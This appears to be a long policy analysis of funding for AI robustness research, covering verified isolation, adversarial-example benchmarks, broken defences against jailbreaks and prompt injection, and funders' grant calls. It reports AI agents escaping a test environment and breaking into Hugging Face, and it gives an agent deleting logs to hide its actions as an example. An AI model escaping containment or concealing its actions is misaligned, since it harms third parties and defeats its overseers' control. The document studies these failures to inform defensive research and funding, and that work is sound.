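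OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, so stronger isolation addresses a real failure. But a verified kernel wouldn't have been enough if someone had given the agents a permitted route to the internet. The helicopter's designers also guarded against this kind of mistake by generating much of the configuration automatically, with proofs that it matched the intended design.

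Isolation does little against jailbreaks, because the dangerous answer comes through a channel that the developer left open on purpose. The helicopter's camera could still send false pictures, and the mission software protected the aircraft by checking them. A chatbot would need a similar check to recognise dangerous help, but nobody can specify what that includes.

### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has taken up the harder problem in a programme called Safeguarded AI. An AI system would supply a proof with each plan it proposes, showing that, according to a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, the plan keeps the risk of harm below an agreed limit. A separate, much simpler program would check the proof before anyone acted on the plan. ARIA later chose Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, as its chief executive.

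The main objection to such proposals is that a proof is only as reliable as its model of the world. Suppose a proof shows that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The proof then can't guarantee a total risk much below 1%. Making the proven limit a thousand times stricter would hardly change that figure, but a better model could.

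This objection is weaker for engineering uses of AI than for chatbots. An electricity grid has known equations and limits, and its operators can compare a model's predictions with measurements every day. Rare events would still be a concern, but the operators could state what the AI must not do. There is no comparable model of what a stranger might do with an answer about viruses. Safeguarded AI could therefore make some industrial uses of AI much safer while doing little to reduce the misuse of chatbots.

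### When AI writes the proofs

Proof was by far the largest part of the work on seL4, and by late 2026 AI systems were writing computer-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. Proofs are unusually safe to delegate to an AI because a small checking program can reject any faulty step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

The seL4 researchers estimated that repeating their work on a new kernel would take eight person-years, six of them on verification. If AI did nine-tenths of the verification, the human work would fall to 2.6 person-years and its cost would fall from $127 to about $41 a line, not counting computation. Faster repairs might matter even more. If AI could fix a broken proof overnight instead of in a person-year, companies could verify software they change every week.

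AI can write specifications too, but the checker can't verify that a specification matches what people want. An AI that misunderstood the request could produce a valid proof of the wrong property, so someone still has to read the specification and confirm that it is right. The abstract specification of seL4 was about a third as long as its code. At that ratio, people would have to read more than three million lines of specification for a system with 10 million lines of code. Making proofs easier to produce will help most where the important rules are short, as they could be for the program that controls what an AI agent may send out of its test environment.

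## What a decade of research on adversarial examples achieved

Governments and foundations have also paid for research on making AI models themselves harder to fool. Most of the early work was on image recognition. It is useful evidence of what robustness funding buys, because researchers tested attacks and defences on the same small pictures for years and tracked the results.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

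In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change too small for people to notice could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as horses, ships and trucks. Each picture is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255, which set the amount of red, green and blue at each point. The attacker may change each number by up to 8.

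Such small changes can do so much damage because they add up. A simple classifier might add some of the 3,072 numbers, subtract the rest and decide by the total. An attacker who shifts each number by 8, in whichever direction does more harm, moves the total by 24,576. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by only about 440. Real classifiers are far more complicated, but this helps explain why they can cope with random noise and still fail against a change designed to fool them.

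The main defence is adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT described in 2017 as a contest between an attacker and a classifier:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change, which must stay within the limit. The classifier f_θ has adjustable numbers θ, and L measures how wrong its answer is. The inner max finds the permitted change to each picture that makes this error largest. E averages the error over all the pictures, and the outer min adjusts θ to make that average as small as possible. In practice, software searches for a harmful change to each training picture, and the classifier learns to label the altered picture correctly.

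Ordinary training leaves out the search for the worst change, so it favors a classifier that gets 5% of normal pictures wrong over one that gets 6% wrong. Adversarial training favors the second if it gets 26% of attacked pictures wrong and the first gets them all wrong. These figures are close to the real ones for an undefended classifier and the best defended one. The search makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

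### Six years of progress and then a plateau

A public leaderboard, RobustBench, retests published defences with a standard set of attack programs. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. These are the records on CIFAR-10, with the undefended classifier for comparison:

| Year of publication | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
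|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 94.78% |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

Between 2018 and 2024, the share of attacked pictures that fooled the best classifier fell from 56% to 26%, with about half the improvement coming by 2019. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the 2024 record holder first. Many researchers had moved on to language models by then, so the lack of progress since 2024 may partly reflect a loss of interest.

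The later gains depended heavily on scale. The 2023 record holder trained on 50 million extra computer-generated images, and its successor used 300 million. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reported that the best models often came from industrial laboratories with large computing budgets, and that extra computation improved robustness less than it improves ordinary accuracy.

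Bartoldson and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, a US government laboratory, set the 2024 record. They estimated that matching human performance through scale alone would take about 10^30 operations, even with unlimited training pictures. That would keep 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time busy for about 3,000 years, and it is up to a billion times the computation their own record took. They also matched the previous record with 20% less computation, but a reduction of that size hardly narrows the gap. The estimate extends a trend far beyond the data, so a new method could make it irrelevant.

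The results also suggest that neither classifiers nor people can reach 100% accuracy on attacked images. Classifiers' robust accuracy levels off near 90% in the projections, and people in a small test also scored about 90%. Some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. The best classifier scored about 74%, which was about 16 points below human performance.

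Even so, 73.71% is far below the adversarial-grade standard. An attacker with ten random pictures to choose from would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that fooled the classifier. The test also covers only one kind of attack, and real attackers don't have to keep their changes within its limit of 8.

### The accuracy that customers would lose

Papers on robustness usually report a defended model's accuracy on normal pictures without saying how well an ordinary model would do. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference for 186 defended models. On CIFAR-10, they were on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 7.6 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The average gaps were larger on harder collections of pictures, such as the photographs in ImageNet, where they were 17.9 and 8.5 points.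 About half of the comparisons in this second group used a similar design because nobody had published an exact match.

The best defended models lose less accuracy on normal pictures. The record holder is 1.1 points behind the undefended classifier on RobustBench, but 5.8 points behind the best ordinary model, which gets 99.5% right. A customer who switched from that model to the record holder would see more than 12 times as many mistakes on those pictures.

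Whether to switch to the defended model depends on how often attacks happen. If all mistakes are equally bad and attacks always fool the ordinary model, the defended model is better only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the pictures. If a mistake on an attacked picture is 100 times as bad as one on an unaltered picture, the threshold falls to about one picture in 1,270. A shop sorting product photographs would have no reason to use the defence, but an army that expects the enemy to interfere with its cameras might.

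### Defences that later attacks broke

The leaderboard's scores have risen steadily, but it leaves out many defences that failed. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference. Seven relied on making it hard for attack software to work out which changes to an input would fool the model. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences, although the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks tailored to each defence.

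Exposing most of these failures required no new science. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, note that the attacks that broke a defence often already existed when its designers published it. RobustBench still lists four defences that classify fewer than 2% of attacked pictures correctly, including two from major conferences.

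Standard attack programs can overestimate robustness too. One defence from 2021 scored 71.28% against them, which would have been a record, but another attack cut its score to 64.20%. In July 2026 Bunzel named a model with a score of 75.28% as the most robust on CIFAR-10. RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack had reduced its score to 73.10%.

The pattern continued with language models, where Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in October 2025. Two of these defences try to stop prompt injection by changing the prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. As few as 1% of attacks from a fixed list succeeded against these two defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one defence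 and 178 on the other.

Nasr and colleagues thought that language-model defences were tested less well than image defences had been a decade earlier. A program that used little computing power could find weaknesses in image defences better than any person, but the best attackers of language models in 2025 were still skilled people, who are expensive and vary in ability. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human red-teamers on one set of scenarios, but few universities could afford the computing power to train such an attacker.

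### The field's criticism of itself

Some of the harshest criticism came from within the field. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues questioned the usual threat model, in which an attacker can alter a picture but must keep the change too small to notice. They found few real situations that fit it. For example, someone who wanted a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it.

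The American military worried about a more realistic attack. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), an official described a sticker that could make a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. Such a sticker can be plainly visible, changing pixel values by more than the 8 that the CIFAR-10 benchmark allows. Years of progress on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would handle such an attack.

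Schwinn and colleagues blame the slow progress mainly on weak evaluation. Researchers focused on raising benchmark scores and thought too little about whether the tests were sound. A funder who judged projects by those scores could easily have paid for defences that didn't work.

A mathematical proof avoids this problem because it can guarantee that no permitted change will fool the classifier on a given picture. One model on RobustBench is proven to classify at least 32.24% of pictures correctly under any permitted attack. It scored 32.64% against the attack programs, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. The record holder's 73.71% has no such proof, and a better attack could still lower it. But the proven model classifies only 44.73% of normal pictures correctly, and most methods of proof failed to work on large collections of pictures or needed far more computation.

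Robustness is harder to define and measure for language models than for image classifiers. Almost everyone agrees that a classifier has failed if it calls a horse a truck, but people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Many tests use an AI judge to decide, and Schwinn and colleagues warned in 2025 that such judges were often only slightly better than guessing. Some tests also count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although the developer may never have trained the model to refuse. A poor score can then reflect a difference in policy rather than a weakness under attack.

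Researchers also lost a simple way to catch faulty tests when they moved from images to language models. An attacker with no limits can replace a picture of a horse with a picture of a truck, so every image defence should fail against that attacker. If one seems to survive, the test is faulty. A language model may survive an automated attacker with no limits just because the attack program is poor, so its survival doesn't show whether the test is faulty.

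Javier Rando and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in 2025, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. Schwinn and colleagues recommend breaking the problem into smaller, measurable parts, such as one type of harm at a time, and testing on open models so that others can repeat the work. That makes results easier to trust, but universities would then spend less time on the commercial models that most people use.

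### Who paid

DARPA launched its main programme on the subject, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019. DARPA's *GARD* explains that attacks were becoming stronger against defences while needing less and less knowledge of the target. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), the agency described researchers as "increasingly pessimistic" and thought defences might be much harder to develop than attacks.

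There seems to be no public total for GARD's funding. A University of Maryland team received $3.1 million, according to UMIACS's *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*. Intel led another team with Georgia Tech under a four-year contract that Intel called "multimillion-dollar". The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, by which time the work was due to be finished.

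Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, paid for university research on robustness as a way to improve AI safety. Its grants included:

| University and lead researcher | Amount |
|---|---|
| MIT, Aleksander Madry | $1,430,000 |
| University of Washington, Ludwig Schmidt | $730,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon, Aditi Raghunathan | $343,235 |
| Stanford, Dimitris Tsipras | $330,792 |
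| UC Berkeley, David Wagner | $330,000 |
| Carnegie Mellon, Zico Kolter | $330,000 |
| UC Santa Cruz, Cihang Xie | $265,000 |
| UC Santa Cruz, Cihang Xie (2023) | $114,000 |

These eight grants come to about $3.87 million, not counting Open Philanthropy's support for Raghunathan's work in August 2021. Most of the grants covered three years. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz* (2023) says that the $114,000 grant would support two graduate students. At the same cost per student, all eight grants would have supported about 68 students.

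These are small sums by the standards of AI companies. The eight grants total less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Open Philanthropy mostly funded researchers rather than offering rewards for particular results. Madry, Schmidt and Tsipras had all worked on the 2017 paper that set out adversarial training, so much of the money went to people who had already made one of the field's main advances. Open Philanthropy described the Stanford grant and the grants to Schmidt and Xie as support for early-career research.

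### What lasted

Better testing methods are the clearest lasting result. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports evaluating more than 120 models and making over 80 available for others to use. It also invites outsiders to try new attacks on the listed models, and such attacks have lowered some inflated scores. DARPA (2021) released GARD's test software and datasets to the public. Much of the work on language models now follows the central lesson that testers should design their attacks for the specific defence they are testing.

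Many researchers ignored that lesson when they moved to language models, as the 12 broken defences show, even though the studies from 2018 and 2020 were already available. Specialists still use good testing methods, but researchers can publish a defence without using those methods.

The field also trained people who later worked on language models. Tramèr and Carlini, who had broken image defences, helped break the 12 language-model defences in 2025. By then Carlini was at Anthropic, and other members of the team were at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Edoardo Debenedetti went from studying CIFAR-10 to leading the work on CaMeL, which protects AI agents by limiting what they can do. Among the grant recipients, Madry led OpenAI's preparedness team for a time and Kolter joined OpenAI's board.

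Image defences seem to have had much less effect on products. DARPA passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office, but DefenseScoop doesn't report that any weapon or sensor uses them. There is also little public evidence that companies sell classifiers trained this way, which is unsurprising because the training makes them much less accurate.

The idea behind adversarial training is now used beyond the classifiers it was developed for. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside the models it attacked, which is close to the contest Madry and colleagues described. Some of the 12 broken defences relied instead on training a model against a fixed list of old attacks. Anthropic's deployed classifiers also learned partly from known jailbreaks, though red-teamers then attacked them in new ways.

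### The best case for the spending

In 2023, FAR.AI judged that the field had made only modest progress despite being well studied. That judgement is fair if the aim was to build image classifiers that nobody could fool. A supporter of the grants could reply that they mainly produced knowledge, especially about which defences don't work.

That knowledge can be worth a great deal. Suppose a company believes a defence lets through 1% of prompt injections when it really lets through 95%. Out of 1,000 attempts, the company expects 10 to succeed, but 950 do. If each success costs a customer $5,000 (an invented figure), the 940 unexpected ones cost $4.7 million, more than the eight grants combined. A company that learned the true rate before launch could choose another defence or give its agents less access.

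Customers also probably wouldn't have paid for most of this research, since few wanted a less accurate classifier. But industrial laboratories published many of the best results, and Intel took part in GARD with public funding. Some of the public money may therefore have replaced what companies would have spent themselves, out of interest in the research or to attract good researchers.

The weakest part of the defence is the credit it gives the grants. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown how to expose bad defences by 2018, while the grants to Xie and Raghunathan are dated 2021 at the earliest. Most of the team that broke the 12 language-model defences worked for AI companies. Researchers might have learned much of the same at about the same time without the grants.

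The grants cost so little that they didn't need to make a large difference to be worthwhile. If they made the company in the example ten percentage points more likely to learn the truth in time, they would have repaid their cost after about 8,200 attempted attacks. If they made it only one point more likely, that would have taken about 82,000 attempts. An attacker could exceed that number by sending one malicious email to 100,000 people whose agents relied on the broken defence.

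## Which robustness work independent funders can add

The university grants were so small that even a slight effect could have justified them. A foundation with $40 million to spend needs a stricter test, because much of that money could go to work that companies were about to pay for. A grant makes products safer only if it funds work that companies wouldn't have funded themselves, and if companies then use the results.

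### Three ways to spend $2 million

In the first model of the stopping point, each unit of protection costs the firm $1 million and halves the chance of a breach, which would cost the firm $100 million and society $100 billion. The firm buys about 6.1 units, leaving a 1.44% chance of a breach. If a foundation gives it two units of the same protection, the firm buys two fewer. Displacement is 100%, and the chance of a breach stays at 1.44%.

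Suppose the foundation instead pays for research that halves the unit cost, c. The stopping point was x* = (1/k) ln(kL/c), and replacing c with c/2 gives

(1/k) ln(2kL/c) = x* + (ln 2)/k.

In this example (ln 2)/k is one unit, so the firm now buys 7.1 units and the chance of a breach falls to 0.72%. Society's expected loss falls by about $720 million. The firm also spends less, $3.56 million instead of $6.12 million, and it may use the savings to make its models more capable, which is the risk described in the equilibrium argument.

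Halving the unit cost saves the firm about $2.6 million in spending and $0.7 million in expected losses, or $3.3 million in all. The firm would therefore pay $2 million for the research itself only if the chance of success were at least 61%. For society, the research is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.3%. Independent funders add the most when they support projects whose chance of success lies between those two figures, though these projects will often fail.

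The benefit also depends on the cost curve. On the curve where each further reduction gets more expensive, halving the cost only lowers the chance of a breach from 10% to 7.1%.

The foundation could also develop a layer of protection beyond the stopping point and give it to the firm, which would have to run it. If the layer halves the remaining 1.44% chance, it saves the firm $720,000 in expected losses. The firm won't use it if running it costs $900,000 in computation and lost sales, although society would gain about $720 million. A regulator could require the layer. A new chief executive who gave outsiders' losses even 1% of the weight of the firm's own would also install it, because they would value it at more than $7 million.

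Even a layer that costs almost nothing to run may add no protection. If the firm can save $1 million by switching off an older layer, it will, and the chance of a breach will return to 1.44%. Anthropic has used its more efficient classifiers mainly to cut costs, which suggests this risk is real.

### What funders have asked for

The *Request for Proposals* (2025) from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, covered 21 areas of technical safety research. Five concerned adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to make an AI system follow safety rules very reliably and another looks for cases where it breaks them. The funder considered this kind of testing necessary to make catastrophic failure unlikely.

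The accompanying guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explains that the foundation most wanted to study competent, goal-directed violations, in which an AI agent takes a series of actions that achieve something its developer tried to forbid. For example, an agent commits a competent violation if it deletes a log to hide its actions, but not if it deletes the wrong file by mistake. Open Philanthropy expected incompetent failures to fade as companies made their models more capable. The fall in hallucination rates during 2026 fits that expectation, and grants for general accuracy would probably have had high displacement.

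Open Philanthropy also cared more about misbehaviour that nobody had tried to cause than about attacks by users. The displacement test supports that preference less now than it did in 2025. Accidental misbehaviour embarrasses developers and can harm their customers, while jailbreaks mostly harm strangers, and OpenAI has spent heavily on preventing accidental misbehaviour since its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the foundation held its preference because it wanted to learn how well developers can instil rules in their models, not because of displacement. That question will matter more as agents gain power, and a company that prevents individual incidents may never answer it.

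Later calls have mostly kept this focus on models that misbehave on their own. The 2026 call from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, comes closest to robustness. In its research agenda, the organisation asks for interventions that still work under adversarial pressure, estimates of failures too rare to appear in tests, and limits on the worst a model could do. It also joined Google DeepMind, ARIA and others in a call on the risks of many interacting agents, summarised in University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*.

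The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund for research on misaligned AI. The UK government promised a second round in February 2026, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but the institute now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. Its Challenge Fund was more relevant to protection against attackers, because it covered attempts to bypass safeguards. The institute's *Grants* says that applicants had to propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

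| Programme | Money offered | Work closest to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | About $40 million in total, with grants of $50,000 to $5 million | Jailbreaks, worst-case training and unlearning |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or from $1 million to more than $5 million | Interventions that withstand pressure, and rare failures |
| Joint call on interacting agents, 2026 | Up to $300,000 or $1 million | Risks that spread between agents |
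| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | More than £27 million in total, up to £1 million each | Preventing harmful actions by misaligned AI |
| Challenge Fund, 2025 | £5 million in total, £50,000 to £200,000 each | Safeguards against misuse |

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call, *Project Tailwind*, seeks people who want to start organisations to work on problems that "no one owns". It compares the missing institutions to aviation's incident investigators and finance's independent auditors. The call gives no grant sizes, but *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field.

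### Five kinds of work compared

Nobody seems to have measured displacement for robustness grants, so the estimates here are judgements based on who suffers from each failure and who already pays to prevent it.

| Work | Likely displacement | What outsiders need | How results reach products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper defences | High at leading companies | Open models and realistic requests | Companies install them to save money |
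| Worst-case training | Low to medium | Model weights and much computation | Companies change how they train models |
| Safeguards for open-weight models | Low | Downloadable models, sometimes with much computation | Nearly every capable open-weight developer adopts them |
| Attack research and public measurement | High for private tests, low for published comparisons | Accounts and permission to attack | Buyers, regulators and insurers put pressure on companies |
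| Verified components | Medium | Specialist engineers and little access to models | Companies install them or buyers require them |

### Cheaper defences

Leading developers already have good reasons to make safeguards cheaper. Anthropic cut the computation for its classifiers to about 1% of what its main model uses and published the method. Two competitors' models were still easy to break in July 2026, so the cost of computation probably wasn't what kept those companies from making their models more robust. A grant for a slightly more efficient classifier would mostly save money for companies that already use classifiers.

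Grants could do more for developers without a large safety team. A free, well-tested classifier that a small company could install in a week would lower its costs much more than Anthropic's. A shared collection of harmless requests that look dangerous, such as questions from chemistry teachers, would help all developers reduce false refusals.

Researchers can build both on open models with modest computing power. A probe is harder to share because it reads one model's internal calculations, so each company would have to train its own. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.05% of harmless requests, researchers would need to test it on about 6,000 representative ones and find none blocked. Outsiders can't see what real customers ask, so they would probably need a company to run the final test on its own traffic.

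### Training for the worst case

Companies train models against attacks that hurt their customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red, but they have less reason to fund a long search for methods that would mainly protect people who aren't customers. Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives to adversarial training because it protects language models poorly against new kinds of attack and reduces their general ability.

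One alternative is latent adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training searches for a prompt that makes the model misbehave. The latent version alters the numbers the model computes as it runs, within a set limit, until the model misbehaves, and then trains it to behave properly despite the alteration. Researchers therefore don't have to find every dangerous prompt.

The distance is hard to choose because the search misses internal states that a clever prompt could produce if it is too small, and the model learns to handle states that no prompt could produce if it is too large. Image researchers faced a similar choice when they set limits on changes to a picture.

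Open Philanthropy required these projects to improve a single model and excluded monitors placed around it, reasoning that monitors have weaknesses too. The restriction is a sensible way to fund neglected research, but the best measured progress against jailbreaks so far has come from classifiers around the model, so a funder who mainly wanted fewer successful jailbreaks next year would drop the restriction.

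Outsiders need a model's weights for this work, so they usually use open models and can't show that a method works on the largest commercial ones. Schmidt Sciences reduces this limitation by offering computing power, credits for using commercial models and help from software engineers. To adopt a method, a company would still have to change its own training, and would do so only if the model stayed as useful. Some of the work that independent funders support would happen without them, because companies also work on alternatives. For example, OpenAI developed one of the three approaches that Open Philanthropy called promising, which teaches a model to reason about its developer's rules before it answers.

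Most projects in this kind of research may fail, so a funder needs to find out quickly which ones have. Paying a separate team to attack each new defence would avoid the main mistake of the image research, where designers tested their own defences too gently.

### Safeguards for open-weight models

Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. As it narrows, safeguards for open-weight models become more valuable, but so far few companies seem to pay outsiders to develop them.

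In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that has released its own open-weight models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service. The company wants researchers to study, among other questions, whether training can improve a model's defensive skills, such as detecting intrusions, while barely improving its ability to attack. Jailbreaking such a model would be less useful to an attacker, because a jailbreak can't unlock a skill the model never learned.

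Another approach is unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Under Open Philanthropy's demanding test, an attacker who has the model's weights but not the removed information must be unable to recover it. Open Philanthropy said that existing methods "utterly fail" to remove the information. Unlearning was the only one of its five adversarial areas that it didn't mark as a favourite, even though it would help with models that nobody can monitor.

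Access is easy because anyone can download the models. Getting enough computation may be harder, since leaving dangerous material out of the original training data means training a new model from scratch. A small grant could pay to test this approach on a small model, but not on one as capable as DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Adoption is the largest obstacle. Attackers need only one capable model without the safeguard, and most leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies that an American or British foundation can't easily influence. Those companies might copy a method that left their models just as useful, but they would have little reason to accept one that made them worse at biology or coding. Funders should therefore judge this research partly by how much ability a protected model loses.

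### Attack research and public measurement

Companies already pay for a lot of private testing. Anthropic pays bounties, and OpenAI hired four testing firms for GPT-5.6. The security company Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading models (Kahn 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A foundation that paid for another test of a company's unreleased model would probably replace some of this spending.

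By contrast, a company with a weak product would prefer that published comparisons didn't exist. In the model, the chance of a breach at the stopping point is c/(kL), where L is the loss the firm expects from a breach. If public tests doubled L, the chance would halve, just as it does when the cost of protection halves. But the firm would spend $7.1 million instead of $6.1 million and would be worse off. It has no reason to pay for the tests itself, so a funder who pays for them should displace little of the firm's own spending.

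Governments are increasingly likely to pay for robustness work. In October 2026 the British government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, about four times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend through its 2025 call. The institute's tests are deeper than most outsiders could manage, but when Davies published how long it took to break companies' models, he didn't name the companies. A foundation could pay to repeat tests like those behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, which did name them, with every important release.

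Outsiders can run basic tests with only the access a customer can buy and an assurance that the company won't ban them. Investigations inside a company need much more. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Redwood Research, whose researcher helped investigate OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Because of that grant, experienced investigators were available when OpenAI needed them and didn't depend on OpenAI for income.

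### Verified components

Companies have some reason to pay for better isolation, since a failure can expose customers' data or let an agent escape a test environment. Amazon already employs specialists in software proofs. Public money also supports this work, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists formal verification teams in its Safeguarded AI programme. A foundation would therefore add most by paying for components that many companies could share but none would build for its competitors, such as a verified program that controls which websites and files an agent can reach.

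Engineers can build such a program without access to a commercial model, because they can assume the model is hostile. They need time more than computing power. The main seL4 proof took about five years, including the pilot project, while Schmidt Sciences gives grants for one to three years. With AI systems that write proofs, a shorter grant may now be enough, provided people can still check the specification.

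A free component can reach products quickly if it is easy to install and doesn't slow the agent down. Otherwise its makers will need a buyer, such as a defence ministry, that refuses to use agents without it. Either way, the component will do little to stop jailbreaks, so a foundation mainly worried about AI helping people make biological weapons should fund other work.

### Attacks that other people can copy

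Funding attack research could help criminals if researchers publish what they find. There is some evidence for this, since the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of an older model and the quickest attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro both relied on published methods.

For closed models, researchers can reduce the danger by telling the company about a weakness first and publishing only the attack's success rate and cost until the company has fixed it. If they kept everything secret, buyers and regulators couldn't tell which products were weak. The objection to publishing is stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. For those models, a funder could reasonably pay for published scores and ask researchers to keep the working attacks private indefinitely.

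### Access on the companies' terms

Outsiders usually can't see the classifiers, monitoring rules and account checks that protect a commercial model, so a university team may spend a year improving a defence that a company has already replaced. Funders can reduce this risk by arranging access before they award money. The AI Security Institute, which has priority access to leading models, assigned its own researchers to help shortlisted applicants to the Challenge Fund.

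Companies decide what outsiders may examine. OpenAI, for example, excluded the quality of its safeguards from the Hugging Face investigation. Funders can't make a company open its systems, even if they pay the investigators' salaries. When a company refuses access, the best alternative is to test through ordinary accounts, because these tests measure the protection an attacker would face.

### Grants beside company budgets

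A foundation can't match what AI companies spend. Few grants would cover even OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That is a good reason not to compete with companies at large-scale automated testing, but it matters much less for work they avoid, such as comparing their products in public. Even a small grant may be most of the money available for that work.

The difference in resources may also shrink. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, although Stan notes that this projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since done so. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Only part of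 this money is likely to go to AI safety.

Money from these sources may be less independent. A foundation whose wealth consists of Anthropic shares would lose money if a test it funded drove away Anthropic's customers. Companies also contribute directly to public programmes. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth. These financial ties need not distort research on training methods, because companies want that research to succeed. The risk is greater for published comparisons, so donors without large holdings in AI companies should probably fund those first.
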